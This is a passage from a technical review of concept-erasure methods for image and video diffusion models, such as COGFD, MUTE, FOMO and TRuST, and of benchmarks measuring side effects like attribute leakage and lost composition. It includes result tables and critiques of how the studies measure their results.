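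The edit clearly separated the target from what it was meant to keep, but it lowered the target's score further than forgetting would require. CLIP's cosines seldom fall below 0, even for unrelated pictures and captions, so −0.39 is lower than an ordinary mismatch would produce. Someone comparing scores could probably work out which relation had been erased.

The paper's examples of what survived are fairly easy tests: a happy child, a hamburger, people drinking coffee and the Eiffel Tower. An adult eating a hamburger, or a child standing next to one, would be a harder test, but the paper gives no separate scores for either. The role-swap check does not help here because reversing the roles produces an impossible scene, a hamburger eating a child.

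The result may not carry over to image generation. The similarity score compares one vector for the whole caption with one for the whole picture, while Stable Diffusion receives a separate vector for each piece of the prompt. Anilkumar and colleagues leave image generators to future work.

### Actions in video models

Researchers have measured the erasure of actions more directly in video models, where a kick or a push spans many frames. *Unlearning Concepts from Text-to-Video Diffusion Models* (2024) left dynamic concepts to future work, and two papers from September 2026 addressed them.

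In *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested 20 actions, most of which one participant does to another, such as pushing, biting and tackling. They scored each video with X-CLIP, a version of CLIP for video. A higher score means the action is more visible.

Methods from image erasure worked poorly on actions. On six of the actions, ESD reduced its own training error by about 97%, but the action score fell by only 0.23 on average, and for punching and slapping it rose. Blanking out the verb's text vectors lowered the score by 0.70 on average but had almost no effect on punching. Liu and Zhang suggest that other words in the prompt can carry part of the information about an action, which an edit limited to the verb would miss.

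Their own method, MUTE, corrects the model's prediction at every denoising step:

$$v_{\text{erased}} = v - \alpha M\,(v - v_{\text{neutral}})$$

Here $v$ is the prediction for the full prompt, and $v_{\text{neutral}}$ is the prediction when an average vector replaces the verb's vectors. $M$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that is largest where the verb matters most, and $\alpha$ is the strength, which Liu and Zhang set to 5. On the video model Wan2.1, MUTE lowered the score by an average of 1.24 over all 20 actions, compared with 0.33 for ESD and 0.09 for UCE. VideoEraser, an existing method that also works during generation, lowered it by 1.09.

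Part of this drop probably comes from disturbing the video in general. In a test on five actions, MUTE lowered the score by 1.84, but a random correction of the same size lowered it by 1.19, about two thirds as much. Results were also weaker on a second model, CogVideoX, where the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.61 and the scores for six of the 20 actions rose. Kicking, tripping and dragging had negative scores before the edit, so CogVideoX may hardly have depicted them even then.

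MUTE does nothing unless the prompt contains the target verb. If the target were "chases", it would leave "the man runs away from the dog" unchanged, and it would weaken "chases" whether the dog or the man did the chasing.

The clearest success comes from Rudnik, Polowczyk and colleagues (2026), in *FOMO*. They trained a small adapter for the video model HunyuanVideo on pairs of prompts that differ mainly in the action. For motions, the training changed only the attention heads whose output varies most from frame to frame. They then used a vision-language model to judge how many videos still showed the action.

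| Erased action | Replacement | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Walking | 100 | 20 |
| Jumping | Standing still | 85 | 0 |
| Dancing | Standing still | 100 | 10 |
| Fighting | Talking calmly | 95 | 0 |
| Brandishing a knife | Holding a knife down | 100 | 45 |
| Sticking out the tongue | Mouth closed | 100 | 0 |

The unedited model drew all six actions reliably, so these drops are much stronger evidence of erasure than a low score on CogVideoX would be. Fighting, the only action that takes two people, disappeared completely. But both people in a fight have the same role, so the result does not show that an edit can treat a chaser differently from the person being chased. Brandishing a knife was the hardest to erase, perhaps because the person and the knife must both stay and only the way the person holds it changes. All the test prompts named the action.

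In a test on animal abuse, Rudnik and colleagues also erased a relation whose participants have different roles, a person hitting a dog. The replacement prompt had the person stand near the dog instead. The share of unsafe videos fell from 59% to 7%, and the edit also worked for other animals. That wider effect is useful if the request is to erase animal abuse, but would count as damage if the request covered only dogs. The replacement prompt also changed the dog from injured to healthy, so some of the improvement may come from removing injuries rather than the hitting.

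An action can also disappear because the whole video stops moving. When Fan and colleagues used VideoEraser to erase nudity from the model Open-Sora, the share of videos with real motion fell from 58% to 19%, and the people in them often didn't carry out the action in the prompt. In the tests on HunyuanVideo, erasing jumping reduced that share from 85% to 10%. Replacing jumping with standing still should reduce motion, but the same drop would occur if the model had become worse at movement in general. Testing the edited model on another action, such as waving, would help to distinguish these explanations, but Rudnik and colleagues report no such test on the models from which they erased motions.

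## Can a combination be erased while its parts survive?

A developer who wants an image model to stop drawing underage drinking has no reason to erase children or wine. Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, gave this task its first formal definition and called it concept combination erasing. They define a combination as a conjunction of concepts:

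$$m = c_1 \wedge c_2 \wedge \dots \wedge c_k$$

"Kids drink wine" is therefore the conjunction of "kid", "drink" and "wine".

The target in their definition is a theme, such as underage drinking, which many combinations can express, including "boys drink beer". After the edit, the model should be much less likely to generate images of the theme but almost as able as before to generate anything else. A method therefore has to find the other combinations that express the theme and separate each combination from its parts.

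Dai and colleagues use the similar phrase "compositional concept erasure" in a different sense in the title of their HGSS paper. They remove a single target from a prompt that also mentions other things, such as the car from "a yellow car and a green tree".

### Listing the combinations

Nie and colleagues' method, COGFD (Concept Graph-based high-level Feature Decoupling), first uses the language model GPT-4 to build a graph of related phrases. One copy of GPT-4, the Generator, receives a theme and a combination and lists the combination's parts, equivalent combinations, and combinations related to it by inclusion. A second copy, the Reviewer, checks the list and returns it for correction until it finds no more errors. COGFD then picks one of the new combinations and repeats the process to extend the graph.

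For "kids drink wine", GPT-4 gave "children consume wine" as an equivalent, and "minor imbibes wine" and "child consumes alcohol" under inclusion. The Generator also produced "youth drinks beverage", which became "youth drinks alcoholic beverages" after review. Without that correction, training would also have targeted pictures of teenagers drinking juice.

The graph still isn't fully consistent. Under inclusion, the entry for "wine" contains a broader term, "alcoholic beverage", alongside narrower ones such as "red wine". "Child consumes alcohol" is likewise broader than "kids drink wine". This is harmless if the target is underage drinking in general, but a developer who wanted to erase only one narrow combination could erase more than that.

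### Pushing the combination away from its parts

COGFD then fine-tunes the model's cross-attention layers and compares the edited copy with a frozen one. Let $D(p)$ be the total difference between the two copies' noise predictions for a prompt $p$ over the early denoising steps. For each combination $m$ that COGFD samples from the graph, training minimises

$$L = \alpha\, e^{-D(m)} + (1-\alpha)\, e^{D(c_1)+\dots+D(c_k)}$$

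The first term falls as the predictions for the combination move away from the original ones, and the second rises as the predictions for the parts do the same.

Nie and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1, which lets the combination move a long way but keeps the parts almost where they were. Before training, every $D$ is zero and the loss is 1. Pushing the combination away can lower the loss by at most 0.1, and $D(m) = 3$ achieves 95% of that. But if the parts drift by a total of only 0.105, the second term rises by 0.1, which cancels even the largest possible gain.

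The first term can't fall below zero, so the push fades once the combination is far from where it started. Plain gradient ascent has no such limit. However, the loss doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. For "kids drink wine", the edited model could lower the loss by leaving out the wine, replacing the child with an adult or drawing something unrelated.

### Why the early steps matter

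Nie and colleagues number the denoising steps from 1,000, where the image is pure noise and generation begins, down to 0. They expected the early steps to matter most because that is when the main structure of an image forms. To test this, they took combinations of an object and a style from the UnlearnCanvas benchmark and erased them by training on different ranges of steps. The table shows CLIP scores on prompts for the combination and on prompts for its parts.

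| Steps used in training | Combination | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 33.13 | 31.40 |
| 0 to 100 | 31.57 | 30.34 |
| 250 to 500 | 31.05 | 30.09 |
| 500 to 750 | 29.57 | 29.90 |
| 750 to 1,000 | 22.38 | 29.75 |
| 990 to 1,000 | 23.09 | 30.05 |

Training on the last steps of generation (timesteps 0 to 100) hardly erased the combination. Training on the first quarter (timesteps 750 to 1,000) lowered the combination's score by 10.75 points and the parts' score by only 1.65. Training on just the first 1% of steps gave almost the same result.

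MACE concentrates on later denoising steps to spare similar concepts. For a combination, it is probably better to intervene in the early steps, because they do much to determine what the picture will contain.

When Nie and colleagues left the links from combinations to their parts out of the graph, the parts' score fell to 25.02, so COGFD no longer protected them well. When they left out the equivalent combinations, the target's score fell only to 27.72.

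### Testing on 99 other combinations

To test whether COGFD erases a whole theme, Nie and colleagues built a dataset called HarmfulCmb, with ten harmful themes and 100 combinations for each. For every theme, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one combination and tested it on the other 99, generating five images for each. People then judged whether each of the 495 images showed the theme. For underage drinking, the training phrase was "child drinking wine", and the test phrases included "minor sipping alcohol at a party".

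COGFD produced fewer harmful images than Concept Ablation, ESD, UCE, SalUn and Forget-Me-Not on all ten themes. Part of this advantage probably arises because GPT-4 wrote both COGFD's graph and the test prompts. COGFD may therefore have trained on phrases much like those in the test, whereas the other methods had no list of such phrases.

The test also doesn't measure what the model can still draw, so a model that could no longer draw children at all would get a perfect score for erasing underage drinking. Nie and colleagues don't give a count for the unedited model either, although when they built the dataset they kept only prompts that had produced the theme in Stable Diffusion.

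### What is left of the objects and styles

The best evidence that the parts survive comes from a test on 100 pairs of an object and a style, such as a cat in sketch style. Nie and colleagues erased each pair separately, then prompted the edited model for other pairs, some sharing the object or style with the erased pair and some sharing neither. The table shows how often, in percent, a classifier still recognised the requested object or style. The unedited model scored 98.8% throughout.

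| Method | Object, shared with erased pair | Object, nothing shared | Style, shared with erased pair | Style, nothing shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COGFD | 93.7 | 94.6 | 92.2 | 97.5 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 91.4 | 42.8 | 89.1 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 89.5 | 73.1 | 85.7 |
| Concept Ablation | 80.9 | 86.3 | 71.8 | 87.5 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 69.4 | 90.1 | 89.7 | 96.1 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 80.2 | 41.1 | 83.0 |

After COGFD erased a cat in sketch style, the model could still draw cats in other styles, with a drop of less than one point, and other things as sketches, with a drop of about five. SalUn kept the object but lost much of the style, Forget-Me-Not kept the style but lost much of the object, and ESD lost much of both. These three methods seem to have erased the pair largely by erasing one or both of its parts.

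Nie and colleagues trained each model until the classifier recognised neither the object nor the style in images from the target prompt. A model that passes this test draws neither a cat nor a sketch when asked for a cat in sketch style. This standard is stricter than it needs to be, because a photograph of a cat would also avoid the erased combination. A method that only had to meet the looser standard might do less damage, so the comparison may overstate the damage ESD or SalUn must do to erase a combination.

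Nie and colleagues also measured how closely the CLIP scores of combinations and their parts moved together during training. The correlation was lowest for COGFD, at 0.82, and between 0.88 and 0.99 for four other methods. This is weaker evidence than the accuracies in the table, because a correlation doesn't show how far the parts' scores fell.

On everyday captions, COGFD did little damage. The CLIP score fell from 30.90 to 30.74, compared with 30.06 after ESD and 30.15 after UCE.

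The evidence is thinner for combinations of two objects than for combinations of an object and a style. Nie and colleagues erased the harmless combination of a child and flowers and published sample pictures in which children and flowers still appeared separately, but they reported no accuracies for such pairs.

Erasing combinations may also help when a user describes a character without naming it. Nie and colleagues point out that after "Superman" is erased, a model might still assemble a lookalike from a man, blue tights and a red cape. Erasing the combination would address this without stopping the model from drawing capes. In one of their examples, the model stopped drawing a recognisable Mickey Mouse after they erased "a mouse in Disney style", though this evidence, too, consists of a few sample pictures.

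### Later methods

*SAEParate*, a method from *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026), erases object-and-style pairs by switching off internal features. When SAeUron, the earlier method of this kind, erased dogs in cartoon style, it also damaged flowers in cartoon style. Kim and colleagues say this happens because an ordinary sparse autoencoder lets related concepts share features.

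SAEParate therefore labels each object-style pair as its own concept and adds a term to the autoencoder's training that pulls together the activations for images of the same pair and pushes apart those for different pairs, even when the pairs share an object or a style. In the paper's sample pictures, it removes dogs in cartoon style but keeps dogs in ink art style and flowers in cartoon style. Training the autoencoder requires labelled examples of combinations, which may be hard to collect for a theme as open-ended as underage drinking.

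Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, criticise COGFD for protecting only against the scenarios in its graph. Their method, TRuST, uses no graph. It looks for the cross-attention weights that most affect the CLIP score between the target prompt and the resulting image, and changes only those. Which weights matter most changes during training, so TRuST repeats the search after every step. A second term in the loss preserves the model's predictions on a set of ordinary captioned photographs.

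Mansi and colleagues recommend one version of TRuST for erasing combinations. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it needed 60 training steps, compared with 150 for COGFD. They report that it also lowered the combinations' CLIP scores more than COGFD did and preserved the parts better. With four combinations erased at once, the CLIP score was 21.1 for those combinations and 30.7 for other prompts.

The size of this drop for the targets is hard to judge because Mansi and colleagues give the unedited model the same score, 31.32, for targeted and other prompts. That score may be a general baseline and not a separate measurement of the targets.

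Mansi and colleagues also attribute some of the damage COGFD does to its fine-tuning of the entire model. This explanation is probably wrong, because COGFD trains only the cross-attention layers, according to Nie and colleagues.

### An independent test on SDXL

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, tested COGFD on a larger model and got much weaker results. Their benchmark, TwoHamsters, has about 20,000 prompts and 51 pairs of concepts, such as a child and a wine bottle, that are harmless alone but can produce a harmful picture together. An automatic classifier checks each image for the first concept, the second concept and harmful content.

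The benchmark has two main measures. Let $N$ be the number of images, $B$ the number in which both concepts appear, and $U$ the number in which both appear and the classifier judges the picture harmful. Then

$$\text{defence rate} = 1-\frac{U}{N}, \qquad \text{conditional defence rate} = 1-\frac{U}{B}$$

The conditional rate corrects for models that seem safe only because they are bad at following prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, has a defence rate of 58.7%, but it draws both concepts in only 48.0% of images, and its conditional rate is 13.9%. The newer FLUX.1 draws both concepts in 99.4% of images, and has a defence rate of 1.6% and a conditional rate of 0.9%.

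Zhang and colleagues tested nine erasure methods on SDXL, including two that only change the prompts, using the ten pairs with the most prompts. The table gives average results, in percent, for the unedited model and five of the edited ones.

| Model | Defence rate | Conditional defence rate | Both target concepts appear | Concept appears when requested alone | Both concepts of unrelated pairs appear |
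|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited SDXL | 22.75 | 6.22 | 81.28 | 95.93 | 88.52 |
| ESD | 39.87 | 14.89 | 66.85 | 93.31 | 71.85 |
| UCE | 38.60 | 10.76 | 65.67 | 93.07 | 70.17 |
| RECE | 32.36 | 6.92 | 71.53 | 86.48 | 66.97 |
| KSCU | 44.62 | 13.13 | 61.00 | 91.32 | 71.41 |
| COGFD | 37.57 | 11.78 | 69.64 | 95.44 | 74.48 |

COGFD raised the defence rate from 22.75% to 37.57%, so it eliminated about 19% of the harmful images. ESD, which was not designed for combinations, eliminated about 22%. KSCU, an earlier method by several of the same researchers, eliminated the most, at 28%. A negative prompt, which lists what the model should leave out and requires no editing of the model, reached a defence rate of 34.12%, close to COGFD's.

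COGFD left the individual concepts almost intact. When a prompt asked for only one of them, it appeared in 95.4% of images, compared with 95.9% before the edit. But COGFD mostly failed to erase the combination, and both concepts still appeared together in 69.6% of images.

### Does the conditional rate suit combination erasing?

The conditional defence rate makes sense for comparing unedited models, but it is a poor measure of an edit meant to keep two concepts apart. Suppose an unedited model draws a child and a wine bottle together in 80 of 100 images, 76 of them harmful. Its defence rate is 24% and its conditional rate is 5%. If an edit halves both counts, to 40 and 38, the defence rate rises to 62% but the conditional rate stays at 5%. If an edit always kept the child and the bottle apart, $B$ would be zero and the conditional rate would be undefined.

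For COGFD, about three quarters of the improvement in the defence rate comes from images in which the two concepts no longer appear together. Nie and colleagues intended this effect, but the conditional rate leaves it out, so a low conditional rate doesn't show that COGFD failed. How often both concepts still appear is stronger evidence against COGFD.

The classifier may also make the conditional rate look too low. Zhang and colleagues trained it on their own benchmark, in which the prompts for a risky pair all ask for a harmful picture and the prompts for single concepts ask for harmless ones. A classifier trained this way could learn to treat any picture of a child and a wine bottle as harmful, even if the bottle belongs to adults at the same table. Its scores had a correlation of 0.83 with experts' ratings on images from TwoHamsters, but only 0.49 on HarmfulCmb, where the combinations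 were new to it.

The damage to unrelated pairs is also uncertain. Based on the table, COGFD seems to have reduced how often these pairs appeared together by 14 points, more than the 11.6-point drop for the pairs it was meant to erase. If so, the edit mainly made the model worse at drawing any two things together.

But the starting figure of 88.5% looks too high. In the benchmark's main test, SDXL drew both concepts in only 76.8% of images across all 51 pairs, and leaving out the prompts related to one pair should not change that figure much. If the true starting figure is near 77%, COGFD lowered it by only two or three points for the unrelated pairs.

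### Were the methods tuned for the wrong model?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to the choice of model, because most erasure methods were developed for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and are hard to apply to SDXL. They also used each method's default settings, which matters particularly for COGFD because settings from a smaller model may stop its training much too early on SDXL. In the test on objects and styles, Nie and colleagues kept training until the target had disappeared. The parts were almost undamaged on SDXL, which suggests that COGFD could have trained for longer before harming them.

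But better settings might not close the whole gap. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older model, is an easier test because it fails to draw both concepts in about half of the images even before an edit. The prompts in TwoHamsters are also more varied than the short phrases in COGFD's graph. A language model wrote the TwoHamsters prompts as full scene descriptions in which the two concepts interact, and erasure often weakens when the wording changes.

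A fairer test would be to apply COGFD to SDXL until the model no longer draws a pair together, then measure how well it draws each part alone and other pairs together. Neither Nie and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report such a test. Mansi and colleagues tried TRuST on SDXL-Turbo, a faster version of SDXL, but only to erase nudity.

### Who is drinking the wine?

A conjunction specifies which concepts are present but not how they relate. Suppose a picture shows a family dinner where an adult drinks wine and a child drinks juice. It contains a child, drinking and wine, so it matches the same conjunction as "kids drink wine", even though it shows no underage drinking.

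COGFD trains on whole phrases, and the text encoder may preserve some of their structure, so its loss can use more information than whether two concepts appear together. But the loss protects only the separate concepts, such as "kid" and "wine", and not harmless pictures that contain both, such as a dinner. An edit that prevented children and wine from appearing in the same picture would satisfy the loss and also do well on HarmfulCmb.

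TwoHamsters has a similar limit. Zhang and colleagues say the harm arises from the relation between two concepts, but their classifier tests only whether each concept is present and whether the whole picture looks harmful. Neither benchmark includes a role-swap check, which on the two dinners would show whether an edit had erased underage drinking or just the presence of children near wine.

Mansi and colleagues come closer to testing a relation. They used TRuST to erase "cat on the table" while keeping "cat under the table". In their sample pictures, the first scene disappears and the second survives, and an automatic question-answering test gives a similar result. In some cases, though, one version of TRuST removed the cat or the table altogether.

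It is also unclear how TRuST could reliably find the weights responsible for "on" rather than "under", because it searches for them using the CLIP score, and CLIP performs close to chance on spatial relations. Even a clear success on this pair would be weak evidence about the two dinners, because a cat and a table can't swap roles the way an adult and a child can.

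## Does erasing one concept damage the others, or the way they combine?

An edit that removes a couch from a picture should leave the plant beside it unchanged, including its colour, size and position. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, SEE (Side Effect Evaluation), to test for such damage.

### From "vehicle" to "small red wooden car"

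SEE arranges its prompts in a hierarchy, with 11 categories, such as vehicles and furniture, above 79 everyday objects, such as cars and couches. Each object has 64 versions, from "car" to "small red wooden car", with up to three attributes (size, colour and material). If the target is "car", the model should also stop drawing red cars but keep drawing buses. If the target is "vehicle", it should stop drawing cars and buses.

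Saha and colleagues applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images for each prompt. The table shows how often, in percent, CLIP recognised the target in any of its versions, the objects the model should have kept, members of an erased category (such as cars after "vehicle" was erased), and an attribute on the wrong object. To test for misplaced attributes, the prompt gave the target an attribute and added a second object. With "a blue couch and a potted plant", for example, the table shows how often the plant was blue. Three question-answering models gave similar results.

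| Model | Target, all versions | Objects to keep | Members of an erased category | Attribute on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 84.2 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 83.5 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 81.3 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 83.3 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 84.3 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 83.4 | 60.0 |

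Adding attributes to the prompt often brought the erased concept back. After an edit to erase "bird", the model drew no bird for the plain word but still drew one for "red bird". The more the prompt's wording differed from the erased term, the more often the concept appeared.

Erasing vehicles, animals, food or furniture by category name had almost no effect on the category's members. CLIP still recognised the category in 88% to 97% of images generated from prompts for its members, about as often as before. The rate fell furthest for "kitchen" and "indoor", to between 57% and 66%, but these are less clear tests because they name places, and a developer who erases "indoor" may not expect objects found indoors, such as teddy bears, to disappear.

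Erasure did the most damage to objects close to the target. Erasing "cup" reduced cups to about 10% of images or less, but it also reduced wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47%. Erasing a compound target could also remove its attribute from other objects. After an edit for "red car", a red bus came out white, and after an edit for "blue couch", none of the methods could draw a blue chair. As with some of the object-and-style pairs in the last section, the edit seems to have erased one part of the combination as well as the combination itself.

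Saha and colleagues list forks among the easiest objects to erase and cars among the hardest, but the unedited model drew a recognisable fork in only 37% of images, compared with 95% for cars. By Ren and colleagues' formula, UCE removed 75% of the forks and 64% of the cars, a modest difference. RECE removed 65% of the forks and 29% of the cars, so there the gap remains large.

Erasing every version of an object works better one version at a time than all at once. Models edited to erase all 63 compound versions of "couch" together still drew couches. Models edited to erase them one after another produced fewer couches, although those edited with RECE and MACE still produced couch-like objects. These results cover only the erased object, so they do not show whether 63 successive edits do more damage to other concepts.

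### Where the blue goes

When an edit removes a blue couch, the colour often moves to the potted plant. Stable Diffusion 1.4 often mixes up attributes, so the plant was already blue in about a third of the unedited model's images, but the edits raised this rate by 17 to 26 percentage points.

Saha and colleagues say that size leaks most, ending up on the wrong object in 66% to 76% of images after erasure, but this already happened in 55% of images before any edit. Size is also hard to judge, because removing a couch can make the donut next to it look large. Colour leakage rose most on average, from 20% to between 46% and 50%.

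The model's cross-attention helps explain the leak. In one example, most of the attention to the word "wooden" came from the area of a bench. After the edit removed the bench, that attention moved to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

CLIP's left-to-right processing of the prompt may contribute. In "a blue couch and a potted plant", the vector for "blue" cannot encode what is blue, because "couch" comes later, but the vector for "couch" can. Replacing what "couch" contributes therefore probably also removes much of the information that tied the colour to the couch. The word "blue" still adds its colour, and the plant is the only named object left.

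On this account, part of the leak comes from the missing noun and would occur however carefully the edit removed that noun. To test this, one could give the unedited model the same prompt with "couch" replaced by a neutral word. If the plant turned blue just as often, the edit would not have damaged the model's general ability to match colours with objects.

In an unedited model, attention to a word is concentrated when the object appears and spreads out when it does not. Saha and colleagues found the opposite in edited models, where attention to the erased word "couch" stayed concentrated when the couch was gone and scattered across the background when it was still there. Methods that erased less of the target also had more scattered attention, though six methods are too few to establish a cause. If a couch appears while attention to "couch" is scattered, the model is probably drawing it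 from other information, such as traces of "couch" in the vectors of later words.

### Lookalikes, fellow artists and word pairs

SEE covers only objects. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) included artists' styles in EraseBench, the benchmark in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, and chose each target's neighbours by their relation to it. Some look like the target, as a tiger looks like a cat. Others are artists with a similar style, such as Edgar Degas and Mary Cassatt, or members of the same narrow category, such as goldfish and guppies. The rest are things people often mention together, such as a lock and a key.

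The table shows how often, in percent, CLIP recognised the target and its neighbours.

| Method | Objects: target | Objects: lookalikes | Styles: target | Styles: similar artists | Word pairs: the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 | 57.5 |
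| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 | 64.6 |

All five methods damaged similar styles more than similar objects. Relative to the unedited model, they kept an average of 81% of the similar objects but only 58% of the similar artists. Part of this difference may come from which objects and artists were chosen as similar. Those chosen for Monet, for example, were his fellow Impressionists Pissarro and Alfred Sisley. UCE did the least damage, but when it was used to erase objects, the erased object still appeared in 42% of the images.

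Neighbours from the same narrow category also suffered, falling from 92% to 67% with MACE, 60% with AdvUnlearn and 37% with Receler.

Erasing one concept in a word pair can damage the other even when the two look different, as a lock and a key do. The unedited model drew a recognisable key in 98% of images. Erasing "lock" lowered this to 83% with UCE, 72% with AdvUnlearn, 59% with ESD, 50% with MACE and 30% with Receler. Shared appearance is an unlikely explanation. The two words often occur together, which may have given them similar text vectors or linked them elsewhere in the model.

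With all five methods, models edited to erase cats, goats and seals still drew unrelated objects (houses and hot air balloons) in every image. Sun and colleagues also found that UCE did little damage to other everyday objects. These results are hard to reconcile with SEE, where accuracy on the objects to keep fell by at least 25 points, although most of them had little to do with the target. SEE's longer prompts may explain some of the difference, since an edited model might draw "bus" correctly but fail on "small blue rubber bus".

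Erasure can also lower the image quality of neighbouring concepts that the model can still generate. Amara and colleagues showed 11 people pairs of images of concepts that should have been kept, one from the original model and one from an edited model. The participants tended to prefer the quality of the original model's images and saw fewer distortions in them, even when the edit was made with UCE.

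Explicitly protecting similar concepts helps only up to a point. When Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added tigers, panthers and other similar animals to the list of protected concepts, those animals looked better, but cats gradually came back. Protecting unrelated concepts, such as houses and boats, did not prevent the similar animals from being distorted.

### What happens to colours, positions and counts?

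An edited model might still draw every object correctly but get worse at combining them. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) erased nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 16 methods, one of them in two versions. They then tested the edited models on prompts unrelated to nudity, such as "a green banana and a brown dog".

The table shows the methods that did the least and the most damage, and some in between. The colour and position scores come from the T2I-CompBench++ benchmark and run from 0 to 1. The last three columns come from GenEval and give the percentage of correct images.

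| Method | Nudity removed (%) | Colour on the right object | Position | One object (%) | Two objects (%) | Counting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 0.357 | 0.117 | 92.5 | 35.1 | 28.1 |
| SPM | 59.0 | 0.345 | 0.125 | 94.7 | 32.3 | 30.9 |
| UCE | 93.5 | 0.351 | 0.092 | 92.8 | 26.8 | 28.8 |
| ACE | 99.5 | 0.351 | 0.080 | 93.8 | 34.3 | 29.1 |
| ESD | 93.0 | 0.260 | 0.086 | 90.3 | 24.0 | 20.9 |
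| MACE | 89.5 | 0.263 | 0.056 | 89.7 | 24.2 | 23.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100 | 0.171 | 0.052 | 93.1 | 19.9 | 25.9 |
| SalUn | 100 | 0.121 | 0.028 | 32.8 | 3.5 | 9.7 |
| Scissorhands | 100 | 0.104 | 0.002 | 4.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| EraseDiff | 100 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

EraseDiff and Scissorhands removed all the nudity, but afterwards the model could hardly draw a single object, so their low scores reflect general damage to the model more than a specific problem with combining things. AdvUnlearn is better evidence of such a problem, because it drew single objects as well as the unedited model did, but its success rate for two objects fell from 35% to 20% and its colour score fell by half.

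Komaei Koma and colleagues report that erasure consistently trades off against composition. Their results show this at the extremes, where SPM did little damage but left 41% of the nudity. The trade-off is weaker in between. ACE removed almost all the nudity with no change in its average score on T2I-CompBench++. One version of ResAlign removed all of it and lost less than 3% of the average score, while MACE removed less nudity than either and lost 17%. The damage to composition therefore depends on the method as well as on how thoroughly it erases.

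Averages can hide damage to spatial relations. UCE's average rose slightly because it gained on shape and texture, but its position score fell by 22%. ACE's position score fell by 31%. Across all the methods, position scores fell the most, by an average of 41%. However, the unedited model had little of this ability to lose, since it placed objects correctly in only 3.3% of images on GenEval.

Relations such as holding or wearing seemed to be the least damaged, with an average drop of 7%. This is weak evidence, because the scores look like raw CLIP similarities, and CLIP is poor at recognising actions. Even EraseDiff, which could rarely draw a single object, scored 64% as high as the unedited model on these relations.

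The study also tested prompts very close to the target, for example by changing "a naked man" to "a man". A question-answering model scored how well each picture matched the new prompt. The unedited model scored 0.273 and UCE 0.268, but AdvUnlearn scored 0.097 and EraseDiff 0.020. AdvUnlearn and EraseDiff had apparently damaged the model's ability to depict a man while erasing nudity.

### Harmless things that appear with the target

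Some harmless concepts often appear in pictures of the concept being erased, as people do in pictures of nudity. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) call these concepts CARE in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*. They tested one for each of three erased concepts: a person for nudity, stars for Van Gogh's style, and freshwater for the tench, a fish. They prompted the edited models for the harmless concept and counted how often CLIP ranked it above 80 unrelated objects.

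| Method | Person, after nudity | Stars, after Van Gogh | Freshwater, after tench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| ESD | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| SPM | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| STEREO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| ReCARE | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

STEREO, which erases many embeddings that lead to the target, lost the most. SPM lost little, but it left 46% of the tench images and 14% of the nudity. MACE is not in the table because Kim and colleagues did not report it for the tench. It kept people at 0.95 but lost almost all the stars, at 0.05, so the damage depends on the target as well as the method.

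ReCARE, their own method, avoids most of this damage. It collects the words that CLIP associates with pictures of the target, discards those too close to the target (such as "naked") or unrelated to it, and trains the model to keep its predictions for the rest. With ordinary prompts, none of the three targets appeared in the model's images. A model can evidently lose the concept of a tench without losing that of freshwater, so erasure need not cause the losses seen with STEREO.

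Human counts support the measurement better than a check with other software does. Across targets and methods, the scores had a correlation of 0.905 with the human counts. Kim and colleagues also replaced CLIP with a similar model, SigLIP, and say that the ranking of the methods stayed the same, but their figures contradict this. With CLIP, AdvUnlearn has one of the lowest scores for people, 0.36, but with SigLIP it has the highest, 0.80.

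### Looking up the category and protecting the colour

HGSS (Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery), the October 2026 method by Dai and colleagues, addresses two of the problems in SEE. Its predecessor, Semantic Surgery, finds words in the prompt that resemble the target and subtracts a matching direction from the text vectors. It misses "poodle" when the target is "mammal", because the words are not similar enough.

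HGSS adds two steps. The first looks up the prompt's words in the WordNet database, which lists a poodle as a kind of dog and a dog as a kind of mammal, so it marks "poodle" for erasure when the target is "mammal". Another rule checks compound words as a whole, so that "baseball bat" does not count as a mammal. The second step adjusts the text vectors three times early in the denoising. It makes each remaining adjective attend to the same part of the image as its noun, and pushes the attention of both away from the areas that other words attend to.

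Dai and colleagues tested each step separately on SEE. Higher is better only for objects to keep.

| Measure (%) | Semantic Surgery | With WordNet step | With attention step | HGSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
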